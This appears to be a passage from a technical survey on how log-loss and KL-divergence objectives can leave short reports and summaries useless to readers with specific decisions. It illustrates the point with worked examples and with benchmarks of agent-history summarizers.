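Belief-divergence objectives normally leave the reader's beliefs free, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. No and Weissman note that the best code with free beliefs may differ from the best code in the twin. A developer could restrict the beliefs to make the theorem apply, but would first have to know the reader's distortion measure.

### A summary for one reader and a full report for another

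The second theorem concerns two readers, one who reads only a summary and one who also reads an appendix. Usually, the second reader would do better with a report of the same total length written only for them. If both readers can do as well as they would with their own separate reports, the source is successively refinable. According to *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Successive Refinement* (No, 2019), researchers know of only a few such sources for ordinary distortion measures.

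No and Weissman prove that any sequence of independent states, each with finitely many possible values, is successively refinable if log loss is the measure for the first reader. The second reader can have any distortion measure. This might suggest that a developer can train the summary on log loss and worry about the second reader later, but the proof begins with the second reader:

1. Use the second reader's distortion measure to find the best reconstruction at the full length.
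2. Degrade this reconstruction until the remaining entropy is the log loss intended for the first reader. No does this by blanking out entries at random.
3. Send the degraded version as the summary, and let the first reader hold the correct posterior given what it contains.
4. Use the appendix to restore the full reconstruction.

The summary is optimal for the first reader because log loss requires only a correct posterior and the right amount of remaining entropy. No and Weissman add that in every optimal solution, the first message is a degraded version of a reconstruction that is best for the second reader.

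A summary written without the second reader in mind can leave that reader worse off. Suppose the second reader of the switch report wants as few errors as possible, and the report can total 500 bits, of which the summary may use 250. Following the proof, the machine finds the best set of 1,000 guesses, 89% of them right, and puts half the guesses in the summary and the other half in the appendix. The second reader ends up with about 110 errors. If the summary instead gives the exact positions of 250 switches, the first reader's log loss is the same, but the appendix has only 250 bits for the other 750 switches, or a third of a bit each. Even the best appendix then leaves about 130 errors.

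In *Single-Shot Lossy Compression for Joint Inference and Reconstruction*, Ülger and Erkip (2023) find a similar result for one reader with two needs. For example, a reader may want both to reconstruct an image, scored by log loss, and to identify what it shows, scored by another measure. Over a wide range of targets, the rate needed for both tasks is the larger of the two separate rates, so the less demanding task adds nothing to the length of the report. Again, this requires a code designed for both tasks. Ülger and Erkip warn that compressing only for reconstruction and then identifying the subject could give worse results.

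Each of these codes depends on knowing the other distortion measure in advance. *Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion* (Mahmood and Wagner, 2021) shows that the encoder can receive it later. The paper's motivating example is images, where some users prefer invented fine detail to blur and others don't. The encoder and decoder share one large list of possible reconstructions. When a request arrives, the encoder receives the user's distortion measure and picks a reconstruction that is close enough by that measure. The decoder never needs the measure, and the extra length per state shrinks towards zero as sequences get longer. One system can therefore serve many users, but it doesn't use log loss, and it sends them different reports.

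### Why merging states singles out log loss

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) give a separate argument for log loss in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They define the benefit of a hint as how much learning it lowers a person's lowest achievable expected loss. They require that describing the states differently never increases this benefit, as long as the new description keeps all the information the states give about the hint.

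Squared error fails this requirement. Suppose that faults A, B and C are equally likely, and a hint reveals whether the fault is A. The hint doesn't help distinguish B from C, so merging them into "not A" loses no information about how the fault relates to the hint. But under squared error, the merger raises the benefit of the hint from 0.33 to 0.44. Under log loss, the benefit is 0.637 nats either way.

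Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more states, the only measure of benefit that meets the requirement is mutual information, which is the benefit under log loss, up to a constant factor. For yes-or-no questions, any symmetric convex function of the probabilities gives an acceptable measure, so the argument doesn't favour log loss over squared error for a question such as whether a valve has stuck.

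The requirement is reasonable for a measure of information, but many real readers don't satisfy it. It covers renaming states as well as merging them, so a hint about A must have the same benefit as an equally informative hint about B. Suppose that fault A does damage worth 100 unless the operator shuts the plant down, which costs 10, and that B and C are harmless. Without a hint, the operator should shut down and pay 10. Learning whether the fault is A reduces the expected cost to 3.33, since the operator then shuts down only one time in three, while learning whether it is B reduces it only to 6.67. Both hints provide 0.637 nats, but the hint about A saves the operator twice as much. The theorem rules out such differences, which is how it leaves log loss as the only option.

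### A log-loss compressor on a specific task

In *Single-Shot Compression for Hypothesis Testing*, Carpi, Garg and Erkip (2021) tested how well a general log-loss compressor serves a reader with a particular task. Their setup is equivalent to a sensor that repeatedly counts the heads in a new set of 12 tosses of the same coin. The coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and a server has to work out which. The sensor can't remember earlier counts, so it encodes each count separately as one of a few messages.

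Carpi and colleagues compared three compressors:

- The log-loss compressor is for reconstructing the counts, whichever coin produced them. Its design doesn't take the server's task into account.
- The greedy compressor repeatedly merges two groups of counts, choosing the merger that least reduces the KL divergence between the two coins' distributions of messages. This divergence determines how quickly the server's errors become rarer as it collects more counts.
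- The optimal compressor comes from a search through every possible grouping.

They simulated a million batches of five counts from each coin, and set the server to mistake the 40% coin for the 60% coin less than 5% of the time. With the greedy compressor, the server mistook the 60% coin for the 40% coin less often than with the log-loss compressor, and at the same rate as with the optimal compressor. The greedy compressor also beat the log-loss compressor when there were 256 possible counts and the coins' chances were 48% and 52%, a case where finding the optimal compressor was no longer feasible.

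The log-loss compressor does badly because it makes the messages as close to equally likely as possible. In Dytso and Cardone's version of the rule, the most likely counts each get their own message, and each remaining count joins the message with the lowest total probability so far. With four messages, this puts 4 heads and 8 heads in the same message. A count of 4 favours the 40% coin by about five to one, and a count of 8 favours the 60% coin just as strongly, so their shared message favours neither coin.

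Applying this rule to all 13 possible counts preserves at most 0.33 of the 0.97 nats of divergence between the coins. Dividing the counts into 0–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–12 preserves 0.88 nats. The server would therefore need almost three times as many counts with the log-loss compressor as with this division to make errors equally rare in the long run.

This isn't a fair test of every use of log loss, because the compressor's target variable was the count, while the server's task depended on the coin. With the coin as the target, log loss would also favour grouping counts that point to the same coin. But choosing that target requires knowing the task, and a universal compressor is supposed to work without that knowledge.

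### What a developer can conclude

The results support different conclusions, and most require some knowledge of the reader. The table includes Painsky and Wornell's theorem, which limits the regret from a class of losses on yes-or-no questions.

| Result | What it supports | What one must know about the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Painsky and Wornell | Reducing KL divergence lowers a limit on many other losses | The loss is smooth and convex, unlike that of a single act-or-not decision |
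| No and Weissman, first theorem | Log loss can express any compression problem | The distortion measure, to calculate the allowed beliefs |
| No and Weissman, second theorem | A summary scored by log loss can be part of the best longer report | The distortion measure of the longer report's reader |
| Jiao and colleagues | Log loss is the natural measure of information about three or more states | Nothing, but the measure ignores which states matter more |
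| Mahmood and Wagner | One system can serve many distortion measures | The measure for each request |

None of these results identifies the facts that a short report should keep when nobody knows the reader's distortion measure.

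## What does log loss leave out when the report must be short?

When a machine can send only a few messages, its average log loss is lowest if it uses them about equally often. A rare state then usually has to share a message with a common one, even if the rare state is the only one in which the reader needs to act. A short report can therefore remove most of a reader's uncertainty without improving the reader's decisions at all. This problem disappears once a report is long enough to leave nothing out.

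### Equally likely messages

Suppose the machine knows its state X exactly, and a fixed rule f assigns one of M messages to each state. If the reader may hold any belief, No and Weissman show that the lowest possible average log loss is

H(X) − max H(f(X)),

where the maximum is over all rules with at most M messages. For any one rule, H(X) − H(f(X)) is the information loss, and a reader who interprets the messages correctly has no misreading loss to add to it.

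The best rule is therefore the one whose messages have the highest entropy. The formula depends only on how likely the states are, not on what they mean. No and Weissman consider only fixed rules, but choosing messages at random can't beat the best fixed rule, because mutual information is a convex function of the probabilities of sending each message in each state.

Suppose a machine is idle 50% of the time, busy 49% and failing 1%. The entropy of its state is 1.07 bits. A one-bit report has two messages, so two of the three states have to share one. If the operator loses 1 by shutting the machine down and 40 from an unattended failure, the operator should shut it down when the chance of a failure is above 1/40, or 2.5%.

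| Report | Information (bits) | Remaining log loss (bits) | Operator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| idle or not | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| busy or not | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| failing or not | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

"Idle or not" has the lowest log loss, slightly below "busy or not". When the operator reads "not idle", the chance of a failure rises from 1% to 2%, which is still too low to justify a shutdown. The operator therefore never shuts the machine down and loses 40 × 0.01 = 0.40 on average, the same as with no report. With "failing or not", the operator shuts the machine down exactly when it is failing, and the average loss is 0.01. The square-root bound on average regret doesn't help to choose between the two reports, because it is 12.5 for "idle or not" and 47 for "failing or not", even though the regret of "failing or not" is zero.

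An operator with more at stake would get some use from "idle or not". If a failure costs 200, an operator without a report has to keep the machine shut down all the time, at a cost of 1. Knowing when the machine is idle halves that cost, but "failing or not" would reduce it to 0.01.

How much a reader loses when two states share a message depends on whether the states call for different actions. Carpi and colleagues derive an exact version of this for the server that has to tell two coins apart. The server loses nothing when two counts of heads are merged if both counts support the two coins in the same proportion. Similarly, this operator loses nothing when "idle" and "busy" share a message, although merging them adds almost one bit to the log loss.

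A developer might try to limit how often the reader is badly surprised, instead of the average log loss. No and Weissman solve this problem too. Suppose a report succeeds if the reader gives the true state a probability of at least 61%. The reader can't give two states that much probability at once, so each message can succeed in only one state. With two messages, the best rule covers the two most likely states. In No and Weissman's solution, one message makes the reader certain that the machine is idle, and the other makes the reader certain that it is busy. The report therefore fails in the 1% of cases in which the machine is failing.

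With many states, even finding the highest-entropy rule is hard. For two messages, this task includes the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. *Bounds on the Entropy of a Function of a Random Variable* (2017) proves that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best rule. Training will usually find only an approximation but will still favour messages of similar probability.

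### Rare facts in written reports

A written report can use far more than two different sentences. A third message, "failing", would solve the problem in the example and would be needed only 1% of the time. The problem returns when there are many facts to report and room for only a few.

A panel of warning lights is a simple case because it always covers the same facts. If the facts are independent, the panel with the lowest log loss shows the ones whose probabilities are closest to 50%. A fact that is true 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so one even-chance fact, which has an entropy of 1 bit, outweighs 12 of them. It also outweighs 87 facts that are each true one time in a thousand, or more than 46,000 that are each true one time in a million.

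This preference depends on how one measures length. A perfectly compressed report could cover a 1% fact in only 0.081 bits on average, and because R(D) = H(X) − D, covering that fact would then reduce log loss by as much as any other use of the same space. But a light on the panel takes up the same room however rarely it comes on, so the preference remains in that case.

A machine that can choose new facts for every report does better. If the machine is failing and the reader still thinks failure has a 1% chance, the divergence is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Leaving out a fact the reader considers 50% likely adds only 1 bit, so the machine should mention the failure when it happens. Log loss has this advantage over a rule that counts the facts a reader gets right.

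However, the penalty for omitting a fact depends on how surprising the fact is, and a surprising fact may be harmless. Suppose an indicator lamp has burned out, which happens one time in a thousand, while the machine is also failing. The report has room for only one of these facts, and the reader draws no conclusions from silence. Leaving out the lamp adds 10.0 bits to the log loss and leaving out the failure adds 6.6, so the report about the lamp scores better. The operator who reads it keeps the machine running and loses 40 instead of 1.

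### When one report is better for every reader

A scheduler would rank the one-bit reports differently from the operator. Suppose the scheduler gains 1 by sending work to an idle machine and loses 1 by sending it to any other machine. It then gains 0.50 on average with the "idle or not" report, but only 0.01 with "failing or not".

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell identifies the pairs of reports on which no two readers disagree. It uses the idea of a garbling. Report B is a garbling of report A if someone who sees only A's message could imitate B by applying a fixed rule, which may involve chance. The imitation has to produce B's messages with the right frequencies in every state. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state the theorem as an equivalence between two conditions:

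- Every reader who responds optimally expects to do at least as well with A as with B, whatever the reader's utilities and prior.
- B is a garbling of A.

If B is a garbling of A, a reader with A can imitate B's message and act on that, so B can't be more useful. The converse, that B must be a garbling of A if it is never more useful, is harder to prove. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, proves it with geometry. Each way of responding to A gives every action some probability in every state, and these probabilities are the coordinates of a point. The points a reader can reach with A form a convex set, which has no dents or holes. If B is not a garbling of A, some way of responding to B gives a point outside this set, and a flat surface separates that point from the set. The coefficients of that surface are the utilities of a reader who does strictly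 better with B than with A.

The theorem explains why most pairs of short reports have no ranking that suits everyone. If the state determines the message in each report, B is a garbling of A only when A's message determines B's. This is never true of two different groupings of the states into the same number of messages. Ten states can be grouped into four messages in 34,105 ways, and for any two of these groupings, some reader does better with the first and another does better with the second.

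Log loss nevertheless ranks almost all of these reports, because it gives each one a single number. When Blackwell's theorem ranks two reports, log loss never reverses the ranking, since a garbling can't increase mutual information. In every other case, the report with the lower log loss is worse for some possible reader. The economist Marschak argued in *Efficient Choice of Information Services* that people should choose information systems by their overall benefit instead of by communication error.

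*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) considers a reader who sees many independent repetitions of a report about the same state. With enough repetitions, some pairs of reports that can't be ranked as single messages can be ranked. This could help with a sensor that sends thousands of readings, but an operator who gets one line about a failing machine has no repetitions to combine.

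Another option is to require agreement only among certain readers. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows which families of readers have a counterpart of Blackwell's theorem. Each reader corresponds to a function that gives the reader's best expected utility at each belief, and the family must be closed under taking the pointwise maximum of two such functions. So a family that includes the operator and the scheduler must also include someone who can read the report before choosing which of their two decisions to make. A developer would still have to know which readers belong in the family.

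One might also compromise between two reports by looking for the least informative report that serves every reader at least as well as either of them. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, explain that such a report always exists when the target variable has only two possible values, but may not exist when it has three or more.

### A more informative report with less value

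Rauh and colleagues give an example in which one report carries more than twice as much information as another but is worth less to a particular reader. Their example is abstract, but it fits a technician inspecting a machine. The machine is sound with probability 3/8, has a blocked filter with probability 3/8 and a worn bearing with probability 1/4. The technician has time to either clean the filter or replace the bearing, and gains 1 if the job fixes a fault.

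The reports X1 and X2 each have two messages, 0 and 1, and each message occurs half the time. The technician's beliefs after each message are as follows.

| Message | Sound | Blocked filter | Worn bearing | Best job | Chance that it fixes a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | clean the filter | 1/2 |
| X1 = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | replace the bearing | 1/2 |
| X2 = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | clean the filter | 1/4 |
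| X2 = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either | 1/2 |

Before any report, the entropy of the machine's condition is 1.561 bits. After X1 it is 1 or 1.5 bits, for an average of 1.25, so X1 carries 0.311 bits of information. After X2 it is 0.811 or 1 bit, for an average of 0.906, so X2 carries 0.656 bits. (Rauh and colleagues print 0.415 instead of 0.811, which is a mistake.)

The technician earns 1/2 on average with X1 and 3/8 with X2. With neither report, the technician could also earn 3/8 on average by always cleaning the filter, so the 0.656 bits in X2 don't increase the technician's average earnings.

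Both reports give the same information about whether the bearing is worn. X2 also gives information about whether the machine is sound or has a blocked filter, but among machines that have a fault, it carries only 0.171 bits about which fault it is, compared with 0.420 for X1. X1 wrongly suggests a worn bearing in a third of the cases where the machine is sound and a third of those where the filter is blocked. X2 never does so when the machine is sound, where a wasted repair would make no difference, but does so in two-thirds of the cases where the filter is blocked.

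A manager who only wants to know whether anything is wrong would prefer X2 instead. The manager's best guess is right 7/8 of the time with X2 but 5/8 of the time with X1, which is no better than always guessing that something is wrong.

In another of their examples, a report that earns the reader nothing is one of the best possible under log loss. States 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely. A reader who acts gains 1 in state 1, loses 1 in state 2, and gains nothing in state 0. A report that only separates state 0 from the others carries 0.918 bits, the most that any fixed rule with two messages can achieve. It earns the reader nothing because states 1 and 2 remain equally likely. The other two ways of splitting the states into two groups also carry 0.918 bits, but each would earn this reader 1/3, so log loss scores the useless report the same as the useful ones.

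Even a noisy report with 0.252 bits does better than the useless one. It sends message 1 whenever the state is 2, and picks message 0 or 1 at random in the other two states. Message 0 therefore rules out state 2, where acting is harmful. The reader acts only on message 0 and earns 1/6 on average.

### Large correlations and small ones

A short report may give the probability of a fault in each of several parts but leave out how the faults are related. A reader who assumes the faults are independent can then have the right probability for each part but the wrong probability that two parts are both faulty. Poupart and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argue that the harm from this mistake has little to do with its size. They studied agents that simplify their beliefs by ignoring some correlations, a method they credit to Boyen and Koller.

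One example is a machine that stamps metal parts. If the machine is faulty, any two parts it makes are likely to be faulty, so faults in different parts can be strongly correlated. But if the factory decides what to do with each part separately, it needs only the probability that each one is faulty, and it can ignore the correlation without any loss.

They then describe a factory where a small correlation matters more than a large one. The stamping machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Parts 1 and 2 each have an 80% chance of a fault if the machine is faulty and 10% if it isn't. Parts 3 and 4 are less sensitive, with chances of 10% and 5%. The factory makes these decisions:

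- It can process or reject part 1 and part 2 separately. Processing a part earns 8 if the part is good and nothing if it is faulty, while rejecting it earns 4.
- It has to process parts 3 and 4 together or reject both. Processing them earns 16 if both are good and 8 if one is, but loses 2,000 if both are faulty. Rejecting them earns 3.3.

The table shows what happens if the factory ignores each correlation.

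| | Parts 1 and 2 | Parts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each part is faulty | 45% | 7.5% |
| True chance that both are faulty | 32.5% | 0.625% |
| Chance if the faults were independent | 20.25% | 0.5625% |
| Divergence from assuming independence (bits) | 0.184 | 0.00006 |
| Regret from assuming independence | 0 | 1.0 |

Processing part 1 or part 2 has an expected return of 4.4, which is better than rejecting it whether or not their faults are related. Processing parts 3 and 4 has a true expected return of 2.3, so the factory should reject them. If the factory assumed their faults were independent, it would calculate a return of 3.55 and process them. Ignoring the correlation between parts 1 and 2 doesn't change the factory's decision, but it produces a divergence more than 3,000 times as large as ignoring the correlation between parts 3 and 4.

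If an agent had room to remember only one of the two correlations, minimizing KL divergence would make it keep the one between parts 1 and 2. Poupart and Boutilier found that two other common distances between distributions lead to the same choice. The small correlation, however, changes the decision only if the chance that the stamping machine is faulty lies between about 44% and 52%.

Poupart and Boutilier (2013), in *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs*, attribute the difference to the direction of the error. Assuming independence subtracts c from the probabilities of "both faulty" and "neither faulty", and adds c to the probability of each case with one faulty part. For parts 1 and 2, c is 0.1225. The total probability that part 1 is faulty doesn't change, so neither does the comparison between processing and rejecting it.

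For parts 3 and 4, c is only 0.000625. Compared with rejecting the parts, processing them loses 2,003.3 if both are faulty, gains 4.7 if one is and gains 12.7 if neither is. The error therefore makes processing look better by

0.000625 × (2,003.3 + 2 × 4.7 − 12.7) = 1.25.

That is enough to turn a disadvantage of 1.0 into an apparent advantage of 0.25. A belief error of any size is harmless if it doesn't change which action looks better, but a developer needs the utilities to calculate whether it does.

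The loss can be much larger when two safety systems share a weakness. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. But the generators share a fuel tank, and they fail together 0.1% of the time. Renting a third generator costs 1, and a blackout costs 5,000.

A manager who knows only the two separate probabilities calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from a blackout and doesn't rent. The true expected loss is 5, so the regret is 4. Leaving out the fuel tank adds only 0.0021 bits to the divergence. If the report has room for one more line, stating any detail that was equally likely to be true or false would reduce log loss more than 400 times as much as mentioning the fuel tank.

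A smaller divergence isn't necessarily safer. If joint failures were a tenth as likely under both assumptions and a blackout were ten times as bad, the regret would still be 4, but the divergence would be about a tenth as large.

### When the report can leave nothing out

A defender of belief-divergence objectives can reply that all these examples depend on a limit on the report. If the report can be any length and the reader interprets it correctly, the machine can state the full-information posterior. The information loss and the misreading loss are then both zero, and every reader can choose the best action. In Blackwell's terms, any other report the machine could write from its observations is a garbling of this one with respect to the target variable.

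The reply is correct, and it removes the loss in each example. With separate messages for "idle", "busy" and "failing", the operator's loss is 0.01 and the scheduler earns 0.50, so they no longer need different reports. A technician who learns the machine's exact condition earns 5/8, more than with either X1 or X2. The factory and the hospital choose correctly if they know the joint probabilities of faults.

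A complete report can also be short. If the machine sends 0 for idle, 10 for busy and 11 for failing, its messages average 1.5 bits, half a bit more than the one-bit report. But in a plant with thousands of sensors, an operator may not have time to read everything that affects the target variable.

A divergence close to zero is not enough either. Saying whether the machine is idle removes 93% of the uncertainty about its state, but everything the operator needs is in the other 7%. With 40 at stake, the square-root bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 only if the average divergence is below about 0.00000005 bits.

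Lengthening the report gradually may not help the operator until the end. Suppose a control panel could have lights for twenty independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and one warning light that comes on 1% of the time. If a developer adds lights in the order that reduces log loss fastest, the warning light comes last. The first twenty lights provide 99.6% of the information but don't warn the operator of a failure.

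## What should the reader's belief be about?

To calculate a belief-divergence objective, a developer has to choose a target variable, and the choice is partly a guess at the reader's goals. If the target is all the information the machine has, a short report may fill up with details nobody needs. If the target is narrower, the report can omit any fact outside it without penalty, however much that fact matters to the reader.

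Suppose a controller knows three unrelated things: which of 16 equally common test programs is running, whether the relief valve is stuck (5% of the time), and whether the backup pump has failed (2% of the time). The display has one line, which always covers the same subject. The table shows how many bits of information a line on each subject would provide about three possible targets.

| The line covers | Target: everything | Target: the valve | Target: the valve and the pump |
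|---|---|---|---|
| the test program | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| the valve | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| the pump | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

If the target includes everything, the line about the test program scores far better than the others. If the target is only the valve, the controller reports on the valve, but the objective would not reward it for mentioning a failed pump even if the display had a second line. Adding the pump to the target solves this, but the developer has to think of the pump first. Similarly, if the developer scores beliefs about each fault separately, the target omits correlations between faults.

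"Everything" isn't a neutral choice either, because it depends on what the machine records. If someone installs a microphone in the plant, the background noise becomes part of the target and may contain more bits than all the faults combined. Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem, since their target is a whole activation, including details that no auditor needs.

### The information bottleneck

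The information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues makes the role of the target explicit. For observations X and a target T, it looks for the way of writing a message M that minimizes

I(M;X) − β I(M;T).

The first term measures the length of the message, and the second measures the information it gives about the target T. The developer will accept at most β nats of length for each nat of information about T. If β is zero, the best policy is to send the same message every time. As β grows, longer and more detailed messages become worthwhile.

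One line tells the operator whether the pipe behind the relief valve is hot. Its length is 0.191 nats, the entropy of the pipe's condition, and it provides 0.064 nats of information about whether the valve has stuck. It therefore scores better than an empty report only if β is above about 3.

For a reader who interprets every message correctly, the belief-divergence objective equals the information loss, I(X;T) − I(M;T). As Painsky and Wornell point out, maximizing I(M;T) at a given length therefore minimizes the objective, so the information bottleneck is a belief-divergence objective with a penalty on length.

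Tishby and colleagues wanted to avoid specifying a distortion measure. In speech, for example, nobody knows exactly which features of the sound a listener's brain uses, so any distortion measure would be based on an arbitrary choice of features. Their method instead requires a second variable, which determines what counts as relevant. A short code for a recording keeps the words if this variable is the transcript, or the sound of the voice if it is the speaker's identity. A developer may find it easier to name such a variable than to write down a distortion measure, but still has to know whether the reader cares about the words or the speaker.

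The formula also shows what happens when the target is everything. If T is X, it becomes

(1 − β) I(M;X),

which depends only on the length of the message. For β below 1 the best report is empty, for β above 1 longer is always better, and all reports of the same length get the same score. This is why the 500-bit reports about the 1,000 switches tied under log loss.

According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review of the field, mutual information seems to have been chosen originally on intuition about relevance, and its connection with compression under log loss came later. KL divergence places limits on other losses, but Painsky and Wornell prove these limits only for beliefs about the same T, so they don't make up for a badly chosen target. For example, a report with a small divergence for the valve may contain no information about the pump.

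### Keeping everything in an agent's history

AI agents now face this choice routinely, because their records of long tasks outgrow what a model can read at once. A common solution is to replace the older part of the record with a summary. *SUMONE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write such summaries, with the entire older part as the target.

Their training method cuts the record into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A second model tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that remains visible. A judge then scores each reconstruction on recall, the share of the original content it recovers, and on precision, the share of its own content that the original supports. The reward for a summary S is

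R = Q − λ |S| / L,

where Q is the average of recall plus precision over the hidden blocks, |S| is the summary's length, L is the maximum length and λ sets the penalty for length. Zhang and colleagues use Q as a substitute for mutual information, which they don't calculate. Each block has the same weight in Q, whether it records a failed test or a long list of file names.

The table below compares the paper's summarizer, SumOne, with the same small model before training and with CoMem, a summarizer trained on the behaviour of the agent that uses the summaries. The maximum score in each column is 1.

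| What the agent reads | Web research | Fixing software | Questions about past chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| SumOne's summaries | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| CoMem's summaries | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| the untrained model's summaries | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

On the first two tasks, SumOne cut the total cost by about three quarters and lost only 0.04. It also beat CoMem, whose training took the agent's behaviour into account. This is good evidence that a broad target can work in practice.

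A broad target may be unusually safe for agents, though, because an agent builds up its history while working on a task, so most of what it records relates to that task. SumOne also reads the task description before it writes a summary. The results were much worse for questions about past chats, where the reader may need a detail from any one of many earlier conversations.

*FOCUS* (2026) describes a narrower target for the same problem. An agent's summary should preserve the information that best predicts what the agent will go on to do, since the agent doesn't need to reconstruct every past event. Nobody can observe this future when writing the summary, so a developer has to predict the agent's next decisions, and the summary may omit whatever those predictions miss.

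### What a wrong guess costs

*GACC-Bench* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much knowing the reader's goal helps and how much a wrong guess hurts. One example text is a study of how New York City took private property for public use. A reader might want to compare the city with national trends, or to examine the statistical evidence that such takings declined. A short summary can't serve both purposes equally well.

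The main comparison used 62 documents and agent records, each with two goals, and 651 questions about them. A language model that never saw the questions shortened each text to a tenth of its length after reading the right goal, no goal or the text's other goal. A second model then tried to answer the questions from the shortened text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model that shortened the text | Other goal | No goal | Right goal |
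|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 27 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 26 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 13 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 18 | 21 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 26 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 23 | 26 | 51 |

Compared with no goal, a wrong goal lowered every model's accuracy by only 3 to 7 percentage points, while the right goal raised it by 17 to 30. If these figures held elsewhere, a developer who guessed the goal correctly more than about 27% of the time would improve average accuracy with any of the six models.

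That calculation treats every question as equally important, but a plant operator would care about some more than others. The test may also exaggerate the effect of the goal in both directions, because Liu and colleagues removed goals that covered information needed to answer another goal's questions. Two real readers of the same report would often need some of the same facts.

Knowing the goal didn't guarantee a complete report either. On the full benchmark of 500 goals, the best model's shortened texts supported correct answers to 57% of the questions. They supported correct answers to every question for only 15% of the goals, compared with 97% for the full texts.

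### Can a score do without a goal?

If information about the whole text reliably predicted success at any task, a developer wouldn't need to choose a narrower target. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging summarizers by how much of this information their summaries carry. Its example is an adviser who writes a briefing for a politician. The briefing succeeds if it leads to the same decisions as the full documents would. Since the adviser may not know what those decisions are, *COSMIC* looks for limits on the error that hold for every task.

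Let X be the full text, M the summary and C the answer to a question that the full text settles. A reader of the summary picks the most probable answer. The upper limit on the error then takes three steps:

1. The average log probability of the answers can't exceed the log of the highest probability. The most probable answer therefore has a probability of at least exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the answer given the summary.
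2. The text determines the answer, so H can't exceed the entropy of the text given the summary.
3. Averaging over summaries gives an error rate of at most 1 − exp(−H(X|M)).

Because H(X|M) is H(X) − I(X;M), this limit equals

1 − κ exp(I(X;M)),

with κ = exp(−H(X)). It falls as the summary's information increases. The lower limit comes from rate-distortion theory. As with each of the 1,000 switches, an error rate of D on a yes-or-no question with even odds requires at least 1 − h(D) bits.

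Both limits are correct, but together they allow almost any error rate. Suppose a reader of the report on 1,000 switches needs to know only the position of switch 700. The lower limit is zero once the report contains one bit. The upper limit stays at 50% or more, no better than guessing, until the report contains more than 999 bits. Both extremes can occur, because a one-bit report on switch 700 lets this reader avoid all errors, while a 999-bit report on all the other switches leaves the reader guessing. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be loose, and rely on experiments to show that the score is useful.

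In those experiments, they converted news articles and summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and estimated the mutual information between them. They also ran four automatic classifiers on each article and its summary, and recorded how often the two received different labels. Across the summarizers, the estimated information had the following correlations with success at preserving the result:

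- 0.63 for whether the text was positive or negative
- 0.59 for whether ChatGPT had written it
- 0.58 for its policy category
- 0.56 for its emotion

The correlation was 0.81 for a fifth test, which measured how similar each summary was to its article using embeddings designed to recognize paraphrases. The score is therefore informative, but BERTScore, an existing measure of text similarity, did slightly better on three of the classifiers and clearly better at detecting ChatGPT's writing. All five tests concern general qualities of a text, and each summarizer's score is an average over many articles, so the results don't show whether a high-scoring summary would mention one rare fact that a reader needed.

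### Measuring information in a compressor's output

A more recent study shows that an information score can be useful, but also that it can easily come to depend on the reader's goal again. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which a small language model, the compressor, shortens a text for a larger model, the predictor, which uses it to answer a question. The texts were patient records, financial filings, scientific papers, chat logs and web pages.

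To estimate the information in a summary z, they compare the probability that the compressor would write z from the actual text with the average probability over N texts, including the actual one. For text number i, the score is

ln { p(z|xᵢ) / [(1/N) Σ p(z|xₗ)] },

where the sum runs over all N texts. The estimate is the average of this score over many summaries. For the smaller compressors, whose own probabilities were unreliable, another model supplied the probabilities.

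Suppose there are 20 patient records, and the compressor would write a certain summary with probability 0.001 from the right record and 0.0001 from each of the others. The average probability over the 20 records is 0.000145, so the score is ln(0.001/0.000145), or 1.93 nats. If the summary could have come only from the right record, the average would be 0.001/20 and the score would be ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

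The estimate cannot exceed ln N, however much information the summary contains, because the actual text always contributes its share to the average. On the patient records, the largest compressors in two model families reached this ceiling. A summary can also reach it by identifying the patient without describing the illness, as long as no other record would lead to the same summary.

Despite the ceiling, the estimates predicted performance well in one test. He et al. measured performance by perplexity, which rises with the predictor's average log loss per word of the correct answer, so lower is better. For factual questions about web pages, the correlation between estimated information and perplexity was −0.84 (R² = 0.71).

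The questions in that test were about a page's topic, why it was important and how it worked, which almost any good summary would cover. The comparison also included compressors of different sizes, and larger ones generally did better on both measures. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the more informative of two reports by the same machine would be more useful to a particular reader.

For most of the other tests, the compressor was given the reader's question and told to include only the information needed to answer it. The score was also conditioned on the question. It measured I(X;Z|Q), the information that the summary Z provides about the text X once the question Q is known. These tests therefore relied on knowing part of the reader's goal. A compressor given a doctor's question about heart disease can leave out most of the patient's record, which a machine reporting to unknown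 readers can't do.

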